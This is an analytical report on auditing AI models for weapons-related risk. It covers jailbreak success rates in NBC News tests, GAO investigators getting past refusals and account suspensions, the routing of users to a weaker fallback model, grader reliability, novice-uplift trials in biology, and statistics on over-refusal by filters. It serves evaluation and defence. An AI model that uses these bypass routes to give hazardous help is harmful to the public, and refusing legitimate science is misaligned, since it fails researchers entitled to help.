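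FORTRESS is the closest of these to a weapons audit. Its results also show why the same test should include safe look-alikes. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 14 for risk and 22 for over-refusal, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost 0 for over-refusal. XSTest is simpler and focuses on misleading words. One of its safe prompts is a routine programming question about how to kill a Python process.

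StrongREJECT's score is an average of answer quality, so a score of 0.1 could mean that one answer in ten was excellent or that all of them were poor. The difference matters for a release decision, so an auditor who uses the set should also report the share of hazardous answers.

Public prompt sets also become less useful over time. Developers can train on the prompts, on purpose or by accident, and they block well-known jailbreaks first. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested them with known jailbreaks of the kind collected in StrongREJECT and reported acceptable answers more than 90% of the time. Two months later, journalists tried a jailbreak of their own.

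### NBC News's test of OpenAI's models

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reported tests of one jailbreak on five OpenAI models. Reporters asked a harmless question, added the jailbreak, and then asked something the model should have refused.

| Model | How the public gets it | Jailbreak succeeded | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, combined | Downloadable weights | 97.2% | 250 |
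| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% | Not given |
| GPT-5 mini | ChatGPT, as a fallback | 49% | Not given |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT, as the main model | 0% | 20 |

GPT-5 looks well defended here, but ChatGPT switched users to GPT-5 mini after 10 messages in five hours on a free account, or 160 messages in three hours on a paid Plus account. An attacker could reach the weaker model without technical skill by sending enough messages. An audit of GPT-5 alone would have made the service look safer than it was.

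The gap in failure rate between GPT-5 and its smaller version is too large to be luck. If GPT-5 had the smaller model's 49% failure rate, the chance of 20 refusals in a row would have been about one in 700,000. The result is consistent with the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on prompt injection.

The figures are a weaker measure of help with weapons, because the questions ranged from making a dangerous poison to defrauding a bank and NBC News published no separate rate for weapons. A biotechnology researcher who reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers doubted that they would work as complete instructions, so a successful jailbreak does not necessarily produce a hazardous answer. The combined figure for the gpt-oss models does not show which did worse, but this hardly matters. If each had half the trials and all seven refusals came from one model, that model would still have answered 94%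 of the time.

The 97% figure applies to people who have the prompt NBC News used, not to jailbreaks in general, because NBC News chose a jailbreak it already knew could work. It is unclear how many people had that prompt. NBC News withheld the wording because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several models, but AI Incident Database's *OpenAI ChatGPT Models Reportedly Jailbroken to Provide Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* describes the prompt as publicly documented. The latest major models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all declined when the reporters tried the same jailbreak with questions about weapons, though they might respond differently to a jailbreak written for them.

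### What a count can prove

Because any test uses a sample, the true failure rate could be somewhat higher or lower than the observed one. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. For a jailbreak that succeeds in 243 of 250 trials, the interval runs from about 94% to 99%. More trials would narrow it, but a release decision doesn't depend on whether a jailbreak works 95% or 98% of the time.

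That calculation treats the trials as independent. If the reporters had asked 25 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question had a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the 250 trials would have been equivalent to about 45 independent ones. The interval would have widened to roughly 88% to 99%, which would not have changed the conclusion. No interval can be calculated for GPT-5 mini because the number of trials is missing. As an example, 49 successes in 100 trials would give an interval of 39% to 59%.

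Small samples are much less useful for showing that failures are rare. A model with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of giving no hazardous answers in n independent trials. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no hazardous answers, which is about 3/n for fairly large n.

| Trials with no hazardous answer | Failure rate could still be as high as |
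|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

GPT-5's 20 refusals in NBC News's test are therefore consistent with a true failure rate as high as about one in seven with this jailbreak. These limits are one-sided; the two-sided method used for the gpt-oss interval would give 17%. If one trial produces a hazardous answer, an auditor needs about 47,000 trials in total, instead of 30,000, to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

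Writing 30,000 weapons prompts by hand is impractical, so an audit of that size depends in practice on prompts generated by another model. These prompts may be minor variations on a few ideas, which would make the effective number of trials far smaller than 30,000. Auditors who report "no failures in 30,000 prompts" should also report how much the prompts differed from one another.

Even a perfect count of failures describes only prompts like those in the test. It doesn't account for jailbreaks that nobody tried, which are a much bigger source of error than sampling. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests had plenty of prompts, but none like the one NBC News used. The figures are also valid only if the graders judged the answers correctly and the developer has not changed the model or its filters since.

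### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate protects less than it seems to when a user can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 299. At GPT-5 mini's rate of 49%, it is 87% after three attempts.

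Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. A prompt that the model has refused 50 times will probably fail again, so blind repetition succeeds less often than the formula predicts, while a person who learns from each refusal and rewrites the request succeeds more often. On a hosted service, the developer may notice the pattern and close the account long before the hundredth try. With an open-weight model, nobody is watching and the attempts take only computing time, so the chance of success over many attempts is the less misleading number to report.

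A hosted model that receives a million hazardous requests across all its users and fails on 1 in 10,000 will give about 100 hazardous answers. The audit provides the failure rate, but counting the hazardous requests requires usage data, which outside auditors rarely have.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A test of a thousand prompts can't directly show what will happen over a hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, presents a method for predicting it. The method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt draws a hazardous answer on a given try, which a simple count of failures leaves out. Two prompts may both get refusals, yet one might draw a hazardous answer once in 10,000 tries and the other once in a billion. The prompts with the highest probabilities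 account for much of the risk.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by computing how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
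4. Extend the line to the share that matters at the larger scale, such as the top 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods. In many distributions, the largest values follow a regular pattern (here, the Gumbel distribution) regardless of the shape of the rest of the distribution. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's probability by a constant factor.

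Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting a hazardous answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have an exponent of about −2.7, or a 1 in 460 chance of a hazardous answer, and the worst in 100,000 will have an exponent of about −1.8, or a 1 in 60 chance. An ordinary test of 1,000 prompts would most likely have recorded no failures.

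Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt gets a single answer. This can be high even if each prompt's risk is low. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, at least one harmful output is more likely than not.

To check the forecasts, the team had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the predictions with the measured results. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. When the team used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% did. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which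 fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

Those are good results for such a hard problem, but the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must therefore often have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to investigate further, but it is too imprecise to certify that a rate is below a legal or internal limit.

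Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same help. The team ran a smaller and more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, by sampling at least 100 answers per request and searching them for a keyword that signaled harmful help. In this check, the forecasts were right three times in four about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes a lot of work, since 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts means 100,000 answers to grade. Auditors of an open-weight model have an advantage because they can use the weights to compute the probabilities directly.

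The bigger limitation, which the method shares with every count above, is that it can't predict what happens when someone invents a new kind of prompt. It only forecasts what would happen with many more prompts like those tested. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers never adapted to a refusal. They also checked the forecasts across no more than three orders of magnitude, far short of the billions of requests that large services handle.

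### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, acted as adaptive attackers in covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

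MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO picked the platforms using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. GAO tested each platform once. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing requests, deleting information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them each time with common techniques, taking less than 12 hours per platform. They then checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

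IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans had flaws. One platform proposed a date that didn't match the intended event, and others supplied inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO still judged the plans largely viable, though it did not test every step. Its investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, and OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from theirs.

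All four tests succeeded, which shows that a determined person could get past these safeguards but not how often that happens. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the platforms could not be ranked because they were tested on different scenarios. The tests also did not cover chemical or biological weapons, where developers concentrate their strongest filters, so the results do not carry over to those fields.

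Anthropic's most serious objection was that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot. GAO says the information was not new, and that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The claim about speed may be right, but nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine, and GAO told the companies that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

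At least one of the four models seems to have been a smaller version. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, which is from Google's faster and cheaper line. GAO hid which platform gave which answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the smaller model was easier to manipulate. The accounts were paid and based in the United States, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it treats such accounts as lower risk than free or foreign ones. The developers have since changed their products. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers, but GAO did not verify this result.

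OpenAI judged that three of the responses fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). If those three came from the 325 responses it reviewed, the failure rate was under 1%. GAO's investigators still got what they wanted from ChatGPT in less than a day. Because a patient attacker cares only about how much work the first success takes, an auditor should report the hours of skilled effort it took as well as the share of prompts on which the model failed.

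## Judging whether an answer would help someone do harm

When NBC News tested the gpt-oss models, it counted a jailbreak as a success if the model gave clear instructions, whether or not they would work. A model can comply fully and still give an answer that is wrong, leaves out the hardest part, or repeats what a web search would find in a minute. An answer can also open with a refusal and then include useful information. Someone therefore has to read the answers and judge how much they would help a person do harm before counting them as hazardous.

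### What a grader scores

| Quality | What the grader checks | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Whether the model attempted the task | A model can comply with nonsense |
| Accuracy | Whether the statements are true | True statements may be textbook background |
| Specificity | Whether someone could act on the details | Invented details look as specific as real ones |
| Completeness | Whether any necessary step is missing | A full list may have its hardest step wrong |
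| Gain over public sources | How much time or skill the answer saves compared with a web search | A large saving on an easy step may not matter |

It makes more sense to require an answer to be accurate before its other qualities count than to average the five scores, because averaging would give a fairly high score to an answer that is willing, specific, complete and false. StrongREJECT, the public test set described earlier, sets such a condition only for willingness, so a made-up procedure can earn a high score by being specific and convincing. Souly and colleagues, who built it, found that jailbreaks which get past refusals tend to make a model's answers worse, so a count of compliant answers usually overstates the danger.

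The grader also needs to know what kind of attacker to assume. A terse answer full of technical terms may help someone with a biology degree but not a beginner. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that auditors describe the assumed attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Without such a description, two graders can correctly give the same answer opposite marks because they have different attackers in mind.

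How much an answer adds to public sources is the hardest quality to score, because an auditor can't judge it from the answer alone. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, told NBC News that scientific papers publish their methods in detail, so anyone who searches for the information will find it. That is true for a person who knows what to search for and can recognise the right result. To test whether the model's answer adds anything, an auditor can give one person the question and a search engine for a fixed time, then ask an expert to compare that person's result with the model's answer without knowing which is which.

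### Expert graders and AI graders

Expert graders are slow. At ten minutes per answer, one expert would need about ten working weeks to grade the 2,500 answers from the earlier example of 250 prompts and ten repeats. Experts also tend to fill in missing details from memory, so a virologist may rate an answer with a vague step as more useful than a novice would find it.

They disagree with one another too, and the usual way of reporting agreement hides it. If two experts each flag 5% of answers as hazardous, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance alone, simply because both pass most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

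κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two experts agreed on 92% of answers, kappa would be only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An audit that reports only "92% agreement" therefore gives readers very little information.

AI graders can mark thousands of answers in an afternoon. Wallace and colleagues report that, for gpt-oss, OpenAI used GPT-4o to mark short answers about laboratory protocols and gave another AI grader detailed rubrics for longer answers. A rubric lists the points that a good answer must contain, which replaces one vague judgment with several narrower ones.

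AI graders make some predictable errors. They may give higher scores for length and fluency, mistake a disclaimer for a refusal, or decline to grade hazardous text. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues padded answers that contained lists by adding reworded copies of the items. Two of the three AI graders they tested picked the padded version more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. Newer graders are probably better at this. But a grader without the relevant biology knowledge can't catch a confidently stated mistake, and a rubric helps only with mistakes its writer foresaw.

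Even a small error rate matters when hazardous answers are rare. If t is the true share of hazardous answers, s the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then:

measured failure rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Suppose 10 answers in 10,000 are hazardous, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 answers, of which 9 are hazardous. The measured failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. Experts can correct this overestimate by reading all 109 flagged answers, which takes a few days.

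Hazardous answers that the grader missed are harder to find. If an expert reads 300 unflagged answers and finds nothing hazardous, up to 1% of the unflagged answers, or about 100, could still be hazardous. It is more efficient to mix in answers that experts have already judged hazardous and count how many the grader catches. Few audits check AI grading as thoroughly as Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) did in the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They validated the graders separately, measuring their accuracy, checking whether the same grader repeated its own verdicts, and comparing the verdicts of a jury of several models.

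### Measuring what a model knows with its refusals off

Grading a model's answers shows what information it reveals, but refusals can hide what it has learned. The released gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused every time. An auditor would have been wrong to treat that score as a measure of the model's knowledge, since OpenAI's retrained version scored higher than the human experts on the same questions.

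To avoid this, the developer makes a copy of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI trained such a copy of gpt-oss, reducing refusals to nearly 0% while keeping the model's scores on general science questions. An outside auditor of a hosted model has to ask the developer for such a copy. Refusals also complicate comparisons with other models. OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past refusals on the threat questions in models it hadn't retrained, but a jailbroken answer may be worse than the model's best.

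The tests fall roughly into three kinds. Knowledge questions ask for facts, often in multiple-choice form. Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that went wrong and ask why. Tacit-knowledge questions ask about know-how that people normally pick up in the lab or from colleagues and rarely write down. OpenAI built one set of these with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and finding an answer might require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field.

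Questions of this last kind are hard to write, because a model may have memorised any answer that is online. For its TroubleshootingBench test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They then introduced an error into a step, described what would happen, and asked for the cause. After quality checks, 52 procedures remained, with three questions each.

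Most of these questions use harmless biology as a substitute for dangerous work that nobody wants to put in a test. They test steps that commonly hold people up. A model that does well on them has skills an attacker would need, but nobody has checked whether it can combine those skills.

### Where expert baselines come from

Developers often report that a model "beats experts", a claim that depends heavily on how they set the expert score. Wallace and colleagues set it in at least three ways. For finding errors in laboratory protocols, the baseline was 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the virology troubleshooting test, it was 22%, the average expert's score. For multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, it was 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

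Pooling experts' answers like this sets a much higher standard for the model. If 11 experts each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they answer independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. A model that scored 70% would do better than the typical expert but worse than the group.

Test conditions also affect how expert scores compare with a model's. Experts who took the virology test and similar ones had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues, conditions very different from a working week in their own laboratory. The experts' 22% on virology also came from questions that included images. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on 101 text-only questions because it can't read images, so its score is only loosely comparable with theirs.

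Multiple-choice scores have a further weakness, because some correct answers are guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from m options, its expected score is:

score = k + (1 − k) / m

On a test with four options per question, a model that can answer only a fifth of the questions scores 40% on average if it guesses the rest. Some tests avoid most of this inflation by requiring the model to pick out every correct statement in a list of four to ten. A random guess then succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

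The main problem, even after correcting for guesses, is that someone planning an experiment doesn't get a list with the right answer on it. They have to notice that there is a problem, ask the right question and tell a good reply from a bad one. Lee and colleagues tested seven models, many of which scored near 80% when asked which biological software performs a given function. Every model did worse when the same kind of choice came up inside a more realistic research scenario, including models that hardly ever refused. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, adds that existing benchmarks often use images chosen for scientific papers. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

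### How gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 and with experts

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with o3, a stronger hosted model it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats.

| Test | What it asks | Expert baseline | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, short answers | Find the error in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Below experts |
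| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice on know-how rarely written down | 80% | Close to experts |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of a biological threat | About 20% | About 0% as released; above experts after retraining |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain a failure in an unpublished procedure | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Ahead of the other open-weight models tested |

James Zhang puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of tacit knowledge, and says the best models scored within five points of the experts. The version OpenAI retrained for biology scored one point above o3 on that test and below it on the other three. Some of these scores have margins of error several points wide, so a one-point difference either way is too small to mean anything.

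The model nearly matches specialists on multiple-choice questions about know-how but falls clearly short of them when it has to find a mistake in a written procedure, which would be a strange combination in a human expert. The results on the long threat questions are less alarming than they look, because experts scored only about 20%. A model could beat that score and still miss most of the points in the rubric.

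Batalis's reading of real answers fits the same pattern. She reviewed ten answers that gpt-oss-120b had given NBC News to questions about biological weapons. Individual steps often appeared correct, and some were technically advanced, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as complete instructions. Ten answers and one reader are a small sample, and NBC News didn't ask anyone to try the steps. Her judgment is still plausible, because if a procedure has ten steps and each is right 80% of the time, all ten will be right only 11% of the time.

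That calculation assumes that the user follows the instructions blindly. A user who can spot the two bad steps and ask again will get much further. No grader can tell from a single answer how far such a user would get, so measuring that requires trials with people.

### Trials at a desk

Researchers call the extra success people get from using a model "uplift". In a small trial that Anthropic commissioned in spring 2025, groups of eight to ten people without relevant scientific experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon. The group with Claude Opus 4 did better than the group with only the internet, but neither produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties.

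A larger study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that AI helped novices a lot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it, a difference of roughly three and a half times. On virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5% and experts 22%, though the experts had at most half an hour per question and the novices had ample time.

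Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, but they had trouble judging the answers. When they reported being 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. On many of the tests they also did worse than the models did alone, so some of them must have rejected correct answers or asked poor questions.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices without it scored slightly higher (58% against 53%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because every participant had received the key scientific paper. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, which graders try to measure as gain over public sources. The task also had an incomplete prompt and some model refusals, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

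### The laboratory trial

None of this shows that a novice could carry out the laboratory work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it remained unclear how much this would help a novice in a laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its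 genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff judged the samples without knowing who had used AI. The models ran without classifiers, which brings the trial closer to the conditions of an open-weight release.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The researchers also pooled results across all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

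Neither result is strong evidence, though people who worry less about AI and biology tend to quote the first and people who worry more tend to quote the second.

So few people finished that the main result doesn't show that the models were safe. One more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With completion this low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% reliability would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

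The pooled estimate doesn't prove uplift either. Its interval includes 1, meaning no effect, and values below 1, meaning that AI made success less likely. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing that completion was low. Other results suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the results give "some confidence" that there was no large effect and show signs of a modest one, which seems right.

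The trial's conditions were also easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and its supplies, never had to obtain anything suspicious, and didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous procedure. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study outside the sessions, and had received only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

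The models used in the trial are now old. Participants began with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two of the eight weeks. This matters less for an audit of a smaller version, because small models have nearly caught up with that generation on Epoch AI's general index. An auditor can run a new small model on the same troubleshooting tests as o3 and Opus 4. The trial is a fair rough guide to how much the new model would help a novice if it scores about the same, but no longer applies if it scores clearly higher.

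### Practical barriers or a patient tutor

One reading of this evidence is that the main obstacles are practical. Most participants failed even with a free laboratory and a choice of the best AI models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells or clean technique look like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less, and the AI group thought AI was less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test, weaponise and release the agent.

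The other reading is that a patient tutor lowers those barriers. Seth Donoughe, SecureBio's director of AI, told NBC News that an attack remains a major challenge in the real world, but that an expert who answers every question with infinite patience is still more useful than none. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which suggests that hands-on skill is easier to pick up than many biologists assumed.

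The best support so far for this second reading came in November 2026, when Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They reviewed participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA assembly task, the only task on which the AI group did worse. The original analysis had counted 56 people in that group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the obstacle seemed to be poor laboratory work. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

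Much of the apparent lack of manual skill was therefore due to bad plans, often ones a model had recommended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Their counts cover only the AI group, and the people who found a workable plan may have been more capable to begin with, so nobody can say how many more would have succeeded with sound advice. Also, 17 of the 29 failed with a plan that could have worked. Better models should remove the planning errors first, but the trial gives little reason to think they would remove the rest.

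A new laboratory trial with 2026 models could test that, but none seems to have appeared. The next randomised trial of similar size, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, had 157 participants and dealt with hacking. Until someone repeats the laboratory work, if a small model plans experiments better than the 2025 models did, an auditor should assume that it would help a novice more than the earlier laboratory trial found, though nobody has measured how much more.

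## Why filters reduce hazardous answers but do not end them

A hosted model that could coach a novice does harm only if the coaching gets past its filters. Two of these filters, refusal training and classifiers, act when the model answers. Each stops most ordinary hazardous requests but misses some, so the number of hazardous answers that reach users depends largely on whether both miss the same requests.

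### Requests unlike the training examples

Refusal training uses examples of harmful requests to teach a model to decline them, and nobody can tell in advance how far the model will generalise from those examples. A harmful request may still get a helpful answer if its wording, its language or the conversation around it differs enough from the examples. Researchers keep finding new jailbreaks after developers have trained their models against the old ones.

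To measure how well refusals generalise, an auditor needs requests that the developer didn't train on. OpenAI included such requests in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which other AI models wrote the attacks, and half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused at high rates, which suggests that it learned more than how to refuse known attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak tests on hacking, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI often builds such tests from attacks that succeeded against its earlier models.

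A high refusal rate on plain requests is weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker. On BioTIER, a test of hazardous biology questions, Meta's deployed Muse Spark refused 98.0%, more than any of the three rival models tested. Yet an automated attacker that could adapt over a whole conversation got disallowed answers from Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. The attack test covered many kinds of disallowed content besides biology, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But an audit that reported only the 98.0% would have left out the model's vulnerability to adaptive attacks.

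### Where a classifier draws the line

A classifier scores each request or answer for how hazardous it looks and blocks anything above a threshold. Some harmless requests score higher than some hazardous ones, so no threshold separates the two groups. Lowering the threshold blocks more hazardous requests but also more harmless ones.

Developers often start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic capped the extra false alarms at half a percentage point on one collection of real conversations, set looser caps on two other tests, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The catch rate was therefore partly a commercial choice. An auditor should ask for the whole curve of catch rates against false alarms, since a single catch rate doesn't show how many more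 false alarms a slightly stricter setting would have caused.

A better classifier can reduce the overlap but not eliminate it, because a student and an attacker may type the same sentence about how a virus enters a cell, and a filter cannot determine a user's purpose from that sentence alone. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the *Irish Times* (2026) that information used to create a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine.

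Developers can also consider who is asking when deciding which questions a model should answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for approved biology organisations, uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind refused 9.4%. Rosalind scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%, with refusals earning no credit. OpenAI apparently considers many of the extra answers acceptable for a vetted laboratory but not for the public, which is a sensible way to handle dual use. However, it also means that some of Astra's refusals turn away legitimate scientists who haven't applied for Rosalind.

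Conversation history can also help detect misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI sorted biology content into traffic-light levels, with red for direct requests for help with bioweapons. OpenAI had concluded that making such a weapon would take weeks or months of work with a model, so it focused on patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every worrying question. This approach only works for a service that can monitor its users over time.

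Filters also make avoidable mistakes by reacting to alarming words. For *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, gave models routine laboratory tasks and dangerous ones in disguise. Models that refused more of the dangerous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio attributes this to surface wording, since a routine task about a pathogen contains many of the words that trigger filters. LatchBio's customers would benefit from fewer refusals, but its explanation fits what other researchers have found.

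*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers 21 models whose refusal rates on harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and finds almost no correlation (−0.03) between those rates and how often the models complied with harmful requests. This may seem to conflict with LatchBio's result because the paper's prompts covered many subjects, while LatchBio's were all biology, where harmless and dangerous work share a vocabulary. Both results suggest that a model that refuses many harmless requests is not necessarily safe.

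Some models handle the trade-off better than others. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 did well both at refusing dangerous biology tasks and at helping with legitimate ones. In Meta's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% of the hazardous BioTIER questions, close to Muse Spark's 98.0%, but wrongly refused only 2.0% of harmless prompts on a general test, against Muse Spark's 8.0%. Developers can therefore still improve both rates at once. Once a classifier is finished, though, moving its threshold improves one rate but worsens the other.

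### Two filters and 100 million requests

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two error rates matter at scale. Suppose a small hosted model receives 100 million requests a day, 100 of them hazardous. Its classifier catches 95% of the hazardous requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of the others.

| | Hazardous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received each day | 100 | 99,999,900 |
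| Blocked | 95 | About 400,000 |
| Let through | 5 | About 99.6 million |

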